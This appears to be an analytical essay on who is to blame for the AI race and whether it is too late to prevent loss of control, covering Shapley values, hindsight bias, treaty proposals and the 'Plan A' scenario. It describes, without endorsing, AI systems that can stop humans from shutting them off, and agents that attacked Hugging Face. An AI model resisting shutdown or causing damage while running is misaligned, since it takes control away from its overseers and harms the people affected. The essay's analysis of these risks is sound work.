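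The United States and China are still competing over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. The restrictions slow China's laboratories, which widens the American lead and in theory gives American laboratories more time to be careful. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, and a treaty limiting training would be harder to verify if each country did so. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they can still buy, as they try to develop substitutes, although Bessent thinks they are many years behind.

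Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they will also have tariffs to settle. Nothing they have agreed to so far would stop a lab in either country from training a larger model.

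## Why the candidate events are hard to rank

These events are hard to rank by the damage they did. Better records would settle some of the facts, but much of the difficulty would remain even with a perfect record, because it comes from how people divide an outcome among its causes.

### Causes without a beginning

The candidate events are hard to rank because each depended on earlier ones. ChatGPT could be blamed for the present race because it brought Google's full resources into the competition, but OpenAI could release it only because Altman, Musk and others had started the company in 2015. Musk wanted a rival to Google largely because Google had bought DeepMind. Hassabis sold DeepMind partly because Hinton's auction showed him how much researchers had come to cost. That auction was possible because Hinton's group had trained a winning network with backpropagation, which applies the chain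 rule, a piece of seventeenth-century calculus.

No event in this chain is clearly the decisive one, so people tend to trace it back only as far as whoever they already wanted to blame. Yudkowsky traces it to Musk, while Landau-Taylor goes further back, to Yudkowsky himself.

Courts face the same regress, and they often stop at the last person who freely chose to do the harmful thing. That rule works for a stabbing, but when applied to AI, the blame always falls on the latest decision. OpenAI's founders, for example, would no longer be to blame once Google's managers acted in December 2022.

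Remote causes tend to matter less because each link is uncertain. Suppose the auction raised the chance of the DeepMind sale by 50 percentage points, the sale did the same for OpenAI's founding, and the founding did the same for a race. If each event affected the race only through the next one, the auction raised the chance of a race by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percentage points, and another 50-point link would halve that.

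But a remote cause may also have many more effects. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all depend on backpropagation, so tracing its influence through only one of them leaves out most of it. The further back an event is, the weaker its influence along each path but the more paths there are, and there is no general rule for whether its total influence is larger or smaller.

### Things nobody did

The complaint that Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment also applies to Claude Shannon and the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who were both at least as able. If AI risk would be lower had Wiener spent his last years on the problem, the same is probably true of hundreds of his contemporaries. The list of helpful things that people failed to do is endless, unlike the list of harmful actions, which is long but finite.

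Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason*, counts omissions among the problem cases for theories of causation. A standard example is a gardener who promises to water a neighbour's plants and forgets. The plants would have lived if either the gardener or the king had watered them, but people blame the gardener because he had promised.

This helps with some of the AI cases. The members of DeepMind's safety board had agreed to oversee its work and met once, so their later inactivity is a real omission by identifiable people. Wiener had made no such commitment, and he had done more than most by publishing a warning.

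Promises show who deserves blame, however, and the people with the most influence may have made none. The Rockefeller Foundation had no duty to ask the founders of AI about safety when they applied for money in 1955, but a safety condition on that grant might have affected the whole field, which was very small. The distinction between acting and failing to act also depends partly on wording. Altman's decision in 2015 to hold back his letter on regulation can be described as either.

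### When either cause would have been enough

The usual test of whether an event mattered is whether the outcome would have been different without it. This test fails when the outcome was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it.

Suppose AI risk is 10% if nobody founds a laboratory and 30% if one or both of two groups do. If both groups found one, the risk would still have been 30% without either one of them. If we weight each event by the difference it made alone, both get zero weight, even though together they tripled the risk.

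Backpropagation is the clearest real example. Several people discovered it separately, so the test gives each of them roughly zero credit, even though the method made modern AI possible. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) makes the same point about calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently. He also imagines ten people who each copy OpenAI's GPT-2 and publish it. If the first copy does all the damage, each person can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused it anyway.

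OpenAI's case is slightly different, because the laboratory that might have replaced it never existed. Philosophers have struggled with cases like this, which they call preemption, where one cause produces the effect and a backup never has to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory that defines causes by this kind of test, later revised it fairly radically because of doubts about preemption.

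Zero is the right answer for a founder who is certain that somebody else will start an equally dangerous laboratory, because starting one then adds no risk. But an agreement between the two founders, or a law that covered them both, would have prevented all 20 points, so zero is the wrong answer for anyone who could influence both. The argument that "it would have happened anyway" can therefore excuse each developer individually, but it doesn't excuse the industry as a whole.

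### Credit that depends on the order

Causes can also reinforce each other. For example, A could be a published recipe for building very large models, and B a surge of investment. Each does little without the other, because developers need money to use the recipe and need the recipe to know how to spend the money. The risk could be 10% with neither, 15% with A alone, 12% with B alone and 30% with both.

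The usual test now assigns too much responsibility. Removing A would lower the risk from 30% to 12%, so A seems responsible for 18 points. Removing only B would lower it from 30% to 15%, so B seems responsible for 15. These add up to 33 points, but the risk rose by only 20.

Going through the events in order and recording what each one adds does give the right total. Unfortunately, the shares then depend on which came first:

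| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5 | 15 |
| B, then A | 18 | 2 |
| Average | 11.5 | 8.5 |

The order of events affects who gets blamed. Investors look reckless if they put in money after researchers have published a recipe for scaling AI, but most of the blame falls on the researchers if they publish the same paper after the money has arrived. OpenAI's scaling laws paper came out about three years before the rush of investment, which may be one reason critics complain more about ChatGPT than about the paper.

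The bottom row of the table is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for dividing the gains of a group among its members. For each possible order, one works out how much an event adds when its turn comes, and then takes the average. With *n* events, the share of event *i* is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here *S* is a set of other events that have already happened, |S| is the number of events in it, and v(S) is the rise in risk they cause together. The factorials count the orders in which exactly those events come before *i*, and the sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.

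The average is less arbitrary than it looks because it is the only way to divide the whole total that meets three conditions, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides on game theory. Interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and if the group plays two separate games, each member's share of the combined total is the sum of that member's shares in each.

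It also fixes the problem in the earlier example. Whichever of the two laboratories comes first adds 20 points and the other adds none, so each gets an average of 10. It assigns each of Sempere's ten copiers a tenth of the damage.

### What the Shapley value leaves open

The shares depend on what counts as one event. In Sempere's invented example of a vaccination campaign, a government provides the clinics and a charity sends out reminders. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies that are all needed.

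The same thing happens with A and B. Suppose the surge in investment needed two decisions, one by a software company and one by a chip maker, and neither would have had any effect alone. The probabilities are unchanged, but there are now three events and six possible orders, so A's share falls from 11.5 points to about 9.3. The two investment decisions get about 5.3 each, or 10.7 together, up from 8.5 when investment was counted as one event. Someone could therefore choose whether A or investment gets more of the blame by describing the investment as one event or two.

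The founding of OpenAI could accurately be counted as one event or as three: Musk's pledge, Altman's plan and Sutskever's decision to join.

A more practical obstacle is the number of estimates required. Two events require four estimates of AI risk, one for each combination of the events happening or not. Ten events require 1,024, and all but one of those describe hypothetical worlds. Some combinations make little sense, such as a world in which OpenAI released ChatGPT but nobody had invented the transformer. These estimates also cover only the baseline risk. Measuring lost influence would require a second estimate for every combination, the risk under the best plan then available.

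Using such shares to make decisions is also open to an objection based on an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, and one donor has already given half. A second donor can spend $1,000 to complete it or to do 10 units of good elsewhere. A simple Shapley calculation credits the second donor with only 7.5 units for completing the project, so by this measure the donor should spend the money elsewhere, which would leave the world 5 units worse off. Sempere's defenders answer that this misapplies the method, because the first gift has already been made and should be treated as fixed, which gives the second donor credit for all 15 units.

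The defenders are right, but their answer limits how useful Shapley values are for AI. Shapley values can divide the blame for 2015 among the people involved, but we can't use them to decide what to do in 2027, because whatever happened before we choose a plan is already settled.

### Knowing how it turned out

All of these calculations require an estimate of how likely an outcome looked beforehand, and people are bad at estimating that once they know what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this experimentally in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

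Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the description. The others also read a sentence stating how the event had ended. Fischhoff varied this sentence between groups, so three out of four of these groups read a false ending.

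Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The reported ending seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons Fischhoff made across six versions of the experiment, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Warning people doesn't help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked students to guess how others who didn't know the ending had answered, and the rise was 8.7 points. Neither rise was significantly smaller than the original effect.

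The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won thought this highly relevant, much more so than students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, Musk's worry in early 2016 about losing to DeepMind now looks like an early sign of the race, but hardly anyone would remember it if OpenAI had run out of money in 2018.

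The evidence for the effect is good but not entirely consistent. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Research on the bias also extends well beyond these experiments. Meuer (2022) describes it in written accounts, including Wikipedia articles, as well as in individual judgement.

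People now know that an AI race took place, so they are likely to overestimate how clearly OpenAI's founders could have foreseen it, and to judge them too harshly. Hindsight cannot have distorted anyone's view of whether AI will end in catastrophe, because nobody knows yet. If AI turns out well, the warnings will probably seem sillier to people in 2050 than they were.

Documents from the time are the best protection against hindsight bias. Alexander published his objection to OpenAI six days after the launch, so knowledge of later events cannot have improved it. Landau-Taylor's account of warning two leaders in 2013 is weaker evidence, because he published it in 2025. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. For things they believed had happened, people remembered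 giving higher probabilities than they really had. Landau-Taylor does admit that he expected a different kind of race, which is some reason to trust his memory.

### No event to point to

The critic of Kokotajlo's post doubted that anyone could find a moment when it all went wrong, and difficulties like these suggest why. In the critic's view, there are only causal models of how AI developed, from crude ones with a few events to detailed ones with millions, and none is the true model that would identify the decisive event. Each can be used to work out what would have happened if something had been different. A more detailed model takes more work to build but allows better planning.

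The example of A and B supports the critic. Splitting one event into two made the model more detailed without affecting its accuracy, but it changed which side deserved more blame.

Some rankings are still better than others. Babbage's decision to describe his engine scores near zero in both crude and detailed models, because later inventors did not depend on him. The founding of OpenAI scores higher in any model where competition between laboratories is dangerous and it was not certain that another laboratory would have taken OpenAI's place. The critic's argument is strongest against rankings of the serious candidates, because a modest change in the model is enough to reverse their order.

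### Was 2015 a critical juncture?

Political scientists answer the critic with the idea of critical junctures, which are short periods when a few people's choices decide what happens for decades. They think institutions spend most of their time in stable periods between these junctures, when nobody can change much. If AI had a critical juncture, the critic would be wrong that there is nothing to point to.

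People use the term loosely. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* complains that when a researcher calls something a critical juncture, it is hard to know exactly what the claim means. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, had already tried to make it stricter. They define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which there is a substantially higher probability than before or afterwards that people's choices will affect the outcome. They add several conditions:

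- The claim has to name an institution, since a crisis for one may leave others untouched.
- The period must be short compared with the process it sets off.
- The alternatives must have been really available, and preferably ones that the people involved considered and narrowly rejected.
- Change is not required. A crisis that ends with the old order restored can still have been a critical juncture.
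- A tipping point does not count. If pressure has built up steadily for years, the moment when something gives way is not one at which choices mattered unusually much.

Their model case is Germany in January 1933. About a dozen people had the power to decide who would govern, and a military regime was still possible. Within a month they had made Hitler chancellor, and his regime lasted twelve years.

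The founding of OpenAI is the most promising candidate in AI. The institution would be the relationship between the laboratories that openly aimed at AGI, and the outcome would be a race between them. OpenAI launched 200 days after Altman's first email, and the race was unmistakable by December 2022, seven years after the launch. Four or five people made the decision, and until the last day Musk was unsure whether Sutskever would join.

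The alternatives are less convincing. Musk agreed to Altman's proposal the day he received it, which doesn't suggest that they nearly decided against founding a laboratory.

Capoccia and Kelemen also propose a measure of how critical a juncture was. It combines the change in the outcome's probability with how long the consequences took to unfold:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

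P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. They offer this as an aid to thinking and don't suggest that historians should calculate scores.

The score shows where the disagreement lies. T₁/T₀ is about 13 for OpenAI. Suppose a race was 95% likely once OpenAI existed. If it was 50% likely before, the score is about 1.1. If it was already 90% likely, the score is about 0.12, roughly a ninth as high. The dates and the people are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how likely a replacement was.

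Capoccia and Kelemen discuss a case much like the pessimistic version. In 1963 and 1964, the European Court of Justice gave two rulings that later made European law superior to national law. Even without these apparent turning points, the court might well have given the same rulings later, because it had a lasting interest in expanding its power and a steady supply of cases. Wealthy people who distrusted Google also had a lasting motive, and researchers kept becoming available.

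The definition also makes it hard to call OpenAI's founding in 2015 a critical juncture. Choices have to matter less after a critical juncture than during it, and the release of ChatGPT and the refusal to pause in 2023 were consequential choices too. The release of ChatGPT looks more like a tipping point, because language models had been improving for years before the public noticed.

The sale of DeepMind fits the idea of a critical juncture better, if we consider only DeepMind's independence. The founders could bargain before they signed, but hardly at all afterwards. So the history of AI does contain critical junctures, but each concerns a particular institution, and AI risk depends on dozens of institutions. The critic's account of a gradual loss of influence with many causes therefore describes the risk as a whole better.

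### A rough date for making plans

The other reply defends the single date as a toy model. The commenter argued that people who want to prevent a catastrophe need a concept between the present and the end of the world to describe when their influence is running out, because a plan that assumes their influence will last until the final day will be nonsense.

This is a good defence when a decision would be the same for every plausible date. Suppose someone in 2026 is considering a six-year doctorate as a way to reduce AI risk, and thinks the point of no return will come between 2028 and 2031. The degree would finish in 2032, after every date in that range, so the decision is the same whichever definition of the date is correct.

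A single date can mislead someone comparing two plans that would both finish in time. On the invented curve from earlier, influence falls steadily from 10 percentage points in 2026 to 1 in 2030. Suppose the point of no return is in mid-2029. One plan would be ready at the start of 2027 and achieve 30% of what is possible then, and the other would be ready at the start of 2029 and achieve 60%. The first plan reduces the risk by about 2.3 points and the second by just under 2, because 7.75 points of influence are left in 2027 and only 3.25 in 2029. Someone who looked only at the date would see that both plans are in time and conclude that the second is twice as good.

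Using the curve, or at least a few points on it, fixes this problem when the timing of a plan is close. Both the curve's values and the date are guesses, but writing down the values lets someone check whether a small change in them would reverse the decision.

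## Whether it is already too late: the arguments on each side

Stuart Russell thinks people may already have passed, without noticing, the point at which the time left before they lose control of AI is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes a 2026 podcast in which Russell describes a later "loss-of-control transition", after which people no longer have a say in what happens. Russell said that most of the people he talks to think the earlier point has passed.

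These people are not a random sample. Russell, for example, runs a research centre devoted to the problem. They may still be right, but their claim is weaker than the article's headline, because the transition they think has passed comes before losing control.

### Six years left and ten needed

Suppose that at the present pace people will lose control of AI in six years, and that solving the control problem will take ten. The threshold has then passed, by four years. The other rows of this table change one assumption at a time:

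| Assumption | Years until loss of control | Years until control is solved | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Five-year halt, safety work continues at full speed | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| Five-year halt, safety work at half speed during it | 11 | 12.5 | −1.5 |
| No halt, safety work twice as fast | 6 | 5 | +1 |

The claim that the threshold has passed assumes that AI developers won't slow down and safety research won't speed up. The half-speed row matters because halting development would keep researchers from studying nearly dangerous systems, and Christiano expects them to learn the most from those.

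The halt doesn't have to start immediately. If safety work continues at full speed in the meantime, then in three years loss of control will be three years away and a solution seven, so a four-year halt will still be enough. But Russell says that people at the companies tell him they are "not really even working on it". If nobody works on it, the solution will still be ten years away by then, and the halt will have to last seven years. Each wasted year adds a year to the necessary halt, and a seven-year halt is presumably much harder to negotiate than a four-year one. Russell's transition is therefore a point of no return only for people who cannot bring about a halt. Governments reach that point when they can no longer impose a long enough halt.

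The claim is also weakened because nobody knows how much time is left or how much is needed. Suppose someone thinks the time left is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 15 years, and the time needed is equally likely to be 2, 10 or 30 years, independently of the time left. With the middle values, 6 years left and 10 needed, the threshold has already passed, but four of the nine combinations leave enough time. This person could truthfully say "we have probably passed that point" while giving humanity a 44% chance of having enough time without any halt.

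### When people could switch AI off but won't

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, is pessimistic about politics rather than research. In *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* (October 2025), he distinguished a hard point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off, from a soft one, when people could still turn them off but won't. He thinks the soft point will probably come first and is roughly as difficult to recover from as the hard one.

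Alfour gave two reasons why people won't turn AI off. In his summary on LessWrong, he says they don't want to, because AI has become too entangled with the economy, the armed forces or their romantic relationships. In the full essay, he says there is too little geopolitical will left. The second reason can hold without the first, because a government might want to turn AI off but not dare to while its rivals keep theirs running.

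One reader offered a small example of people not wanting to lose an AI system. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, but users were so attached to GPT-4o that the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, so that attachment did not amount to a point of no return. Withdrawing a system that ran hospitals or air defences would be much harder.

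Alfour also thinks that some lesser points of no return have already passed. In the past, a single G20 country could conceivably have made banning superintelligence a priority, or a single Western country could have decided to fight the technology companies and led others in doing so. He considers it inconceivable now that one country would act alone and lead others in this way.

A reader disagreed and suggested several ways one country might act. Xi Jinping might decide that superintelligence had to be stopped, demand international negotiations and threaten nuclear war. A democracy with mass unemployment might elect a government that opposed AI. The reader admitted that none of these was very pleasant and that any of them might fail, because a small developer could still build superintelligence. Threatening nuclear war to prevent an AI catastrophe could also cause a different catastrophe,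 so these examples are better evidence that one country could act than that it should. Alfour's claim covers only countries acting alone, and his post about how middle powers may prevent superintelligence suggests that he still has some hope for groups of them.

Alfour answered the objection that political will can return by saying he meant a state in which "everything is so captive" that nobody has an independent will to govern, which is worse than nobody wanting regulation at a given moment.

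This answers the objection, but it makes the soft point hard to recognise, because a captive government and an uninterested one both fail to act. Elections are one way to tell them apart. Doug Fiefia won in Utah after the White House opposed his AI bill, which would be surprising if AI companies and their allies had already captured politics. But Utah is only one state, and winning an election is easier than shutting down a system that the economy depends on.

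### Altman's event horizon

In June 2025, Sam Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing inside a black hole's event horizon can escape, so the phrase sounds like an admission that it is too late, though Altman seemed pleased.

Fortune (2025) took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. His post mostly supports this reading. He wrote that researchers were using AI tools to do AI research faster, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He acknowledged that it differed from a system rewriting its own code unaided. He also thought the least likely scientific discoveries had already been made, and that robots, cures and new jobs would follow gradually.

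Altman believed that people still had control. He recommended solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, which would be pointless advice if it were too late for alignment. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it clearly would not be.

Altman's statement is therefore a forecast that superintelligence is coming, and whether it comes true depends partly on what he and a few others decide to do. His company's pauses in 2026 and his proposal for a ceiling on AI's intelligence were modest steps, but they would have been impossible if he had really crossed an event horizon.

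### What a treaty could still enforce

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, is among the most pessimistic organisations working on AI risk, but it has published a detailed plan for stopping superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. They thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it at once, but said the political will did not yet exist.

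The plan assumes that governments will use nearly all the powers they have over an industry:

- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and supervision.
- **Chips.** Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
- **Research.** Governments ban the research that would make AI generally more capable, and check on the researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.
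- **Enforcement.** The coalition begins with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that breaks the rules, and can escalate to other ways of disrupting its project.

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

The treaty is enforceable because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. If the United States halted alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, without the rest of the world, would probably gain a couple of years.

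Several things would make the treaty harder to enforce, and all of them get worse with delay. More chips spread around the world, and governments have more time to build secret data centres. Developers also learn to do more with less computing power. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to a third each year. If this continues, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today will need

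10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

operations after *n* years. This falls to 10²² after about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. At that point, someone could train an equally capable model without needing anyone's approval. This is why the treaty bans research as well as large training runs. A single discovery can also be worth several years of ordinary progress. One estimate credits the transformer with reducing the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth.

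The other deadline is the point when someone trains a system that is dangerous merely to run. Limits on training would then not be enough. Governments would also have to control how people use chips they already own, which would require far more intrusive inspections. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did real damage just by running, although they came nowhere near taking control from humans. This deadline may be closer than it was when MIRI published its treaty, but nothing suggests it has passed.

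MIRI has therefore shown fairly well that it was not too late in late 2025 for a treaty that major governments were determined to enforce. It could still have been too late for everyone else. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true, but a government must believe in the danger before it will act on it.

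### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, proposes something more flexible. He thinks people should at least create the option to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He calls this "building the brakes", and he accepts many ways of slowing down. One company might slow down because it has a comfortable lead, or drop out of the race. A government could make companies prove that a system is safe before they build it, as it does with nuclear power stations, or several governments could sign a treaty.

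Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more pessimistic about international agreements, but he doesn't think either should be ruled out. Political will may change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and governments have made efforts on a similar scale before. He also challenges the common assumption that countries racing to build AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by rushing no matter what the others do.

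In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. To work out whether the country should rush, suppose, with invented numbers, that it values winning at 1, a shared outcome at 0.7, its rival winning at 0.4 and extinction at 0, and that it has an even chance of winning if both rush.

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
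|---|---|---|
| **Country rushes** | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **Country holds back** | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The country should do whatever its rival does, whether that is rushing or holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for hares if they don't trust each other. With these numbers, the country should hold back if it is more than about 57% sure that its rival will do the same. Even an imperfect inspection regime can be useful if it raises each side's confidence above that level.

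Russell describes the heads of AI companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, but his own evidence fits a stag hunt better. He says Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis both want to stop, provided everyone else does. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would want to continue even if everyone else stopped.

In a stag hunt, saying it is too late can also help make it true. If each government assumes that the other will never stop, both rush, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. But the example depends on its values, and a country that valued a shared outcome at less than about 0.56 would rush whatever its rival did. So would a government that did not believe in the 50% risk, and Carlsmith admits that one such government could spoil an agreement.

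He also says slowing down could do harm by concentrating power over AI in a few hands, giving authoritarian governments an advantage, or provoking a backlash without making anyone safer. He supports serious efforts to restrain development, but he disagrees with people who want AI safety researchers to abandon technical work and campaign only for restraint.

### Plan A

Kokotajlo himself helped write a plan for avoiding a point of no return. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its subtitle, *Plan A*, indicates that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo still thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present race conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

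Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes how the deal works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and data centres' electricity use. They move the chips into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

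The two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Developers keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. MIRI's treaty would instead freeze AI at its present level. MIRI calls a plan similar to the governments' an irresponsible gamble, because early human-level systems may be unable or unwilling to solve alignment. Alexander argues that waiting has risks too. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and each year's progress makes secret training easier, so he thinks the deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

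The plan therefore assumes some of the most powerful actions available to anyone. Kokotajlo's original definition covered what people working to reduce AI risk could still do, whereas *AI 2040* relies on two governments. If he is right that only those governments can make enough difference, people working to reduce AI risk may have lost most of their direct influence and may now be able to help mainly through persuasion.

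Persuasion is also the weakest part of the plan. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan seems to assume political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, though most politicians regard AI and China as separate issues. Alexander acknowledges this assumption, saying that the America in the scenario makes only good choices. *AI 2040* is therefore evidence that two determined governments could still greatly reduce the risk, but it provides much less evidence about whether they will be determined.

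The timing is tight even if the plan goes as written. In the scenario, candidates in the 2028 presidential election debate what to do, and the winner then acts. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he expected superintelligence before 2030 if nobody slowed down. If it arrives before the next president takes office in January 2029, the plan starts too late. He also regretted leaving out serious domestic regulation before the deal with China, and now thinks such regulation would make a deal more likely. He was encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for governments to be able to slow development.

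### Knowing more and being able to do less

All these proposals rely to some extent on people understanding the danger better as it gets closer. In a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord examined when such work does the most good. The main reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness, the problem Wiener had in 1960 of seeing distant threats less clearly than near ones.

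Ord also gave reasons to do some kinds of work early. A field is easier to redirect while it is small. Learning useful skills or recruiting people early brings more benefit over time. Some research has to happen in order because each step needs the result of the last. He therefore recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, and on the specific risks in the decades after. By that schedule, most people should now be working directly on the specific risks.

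Russell's threshold depends partly on whether the research has to be done in order. If solving control would take ten years because there are too few researchers, hiring more could shorten that. But if it requires ten year-long experiments, each depending on the one before, hiring would make little difference and only a halt would help.

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a more discouraging side of the same problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with cars. Its members could have done a great deal about cars,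 but they could not have foreseen what cars would do to cities.

People often read the Collingridge dilemma as showing that control always comes too early or too late. But if knowledge rises while the power to change things falls, influence may be greatest somewhere in between, as in this invented example:

| Stage | Share of useful actions that people can identify | Risk reduction if they knew them all | Influence |
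|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 40 points | 4 points |
| Middle | 50% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Late | 90% | 5 points | 4.5 points |

People could have done little with the chance they had at the start, although someone who looked only at the middle column of numbers would conclude that it was their best chance and that they had wasted it.

It is hard to tell which stage AI has reached. People learned more from the attack on Hugging Face than from years of argument about whether one could happen, and several of the 2026 pauses followed it. But those pauses were short, and MIRI's reasons for expecting enforcement to get harder with time apply even as the public becomes more alarmed.

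The head of one AI company told Russell that governments would not intervene effectively until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He considered such a disaster the best case, because the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible one later. He may be right about how governments behave, but relying on a disaster is a poor plan. Nobody can choose its size, and one that killed thousands of people without involving loss of control might lead to laws aimed at the wrong problem.

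Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can reverse later, and Carlsmith's brakes follow the same principle. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the plan's monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. A government that began developing it only after a disaster might therefore lose the period in which voters were most willing to support a halt. Registering chips and training inspectors now would cost little by comparison and be useful even if no one can yet say when to use them.

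### Acting as if it is not too late

Another argument is that the answer makes no difference to what people should do. If it is already too late, nothing anyone does will matter, and if it isn't, action may matter a great deal, so people should act as if it is not too late.

Part of this is sound. The probability that it is too late makes no difference when comparing two ways of reducing AI risk. Suppose that probability is 90%, and that if it is not too late, one plan would reduce AI risk by three percentage points and another by two. Their expected effects are 0.3 and 0.2 points. If the probability is 50% instead, their expected effects are 1.5 and 1 points. In both cases, the first plan's expected effect is one and a half times the second's.

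The chance that it is already too late matters when comparing work on AI risk with something else. A doctor who leaves medicine to work on AI policy gives up treating patients, who would benefit even if a catastrophe came in ten years. The more likely it is to be too late, the stronger the case for staying in medicine. The same is true of having children or spending time with one's parents, and nearly everyone has something that would still matter if it were too late.

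The argument also doesn't determine which plan to choose, because there are many ways for it not to be too late. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy enough for more research to help, a 5% chance that governments are willing to sign a treaty, and a 75% chance that nothing will help. Suppose also that more research would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, but only in the first case, and that a campaign for a treaty would reduce it by 30 points, but only in the second. On average, the research reduces the risk by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point and the campaign by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. The campaign is better, even though the case in which it works is a quarter as likely. Even if the hopeless 75% is ignored, choosing a plan still requires estimating how likely each of the other cases is and how much each plan would help in it.

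People can easily avoid this work by assuming whatever makes their favourite plan succeed. A researcher might assume that there are ten years left, that alignment is fairly easy and that the companies will use the results. If these assumptions are independent and each has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 3%. Yudkowsky warned against planning for comfortable but improbable worlds in April 2022, though he is more pessimistic than almost anyone. He suggested that people who expect to fail should judge their work by how much it improves humanity's odds.

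Neither "too late" nor "not too late" describes the situation well if people still have a little influence over AI risk. Someone who acts as if it is not too late may campaign for a treaty that has almost no chance, and neglect a dull improvement to a company's monitoring that would reliably reduce the risk a little. If everyone working on AI risk could together reduce it by only 0.1 percentage points, they would still save about 8 million of the people now alive, on average. If 10,000 people did this work, that would be 800 lives each, probably far more than most of them could save in another job.

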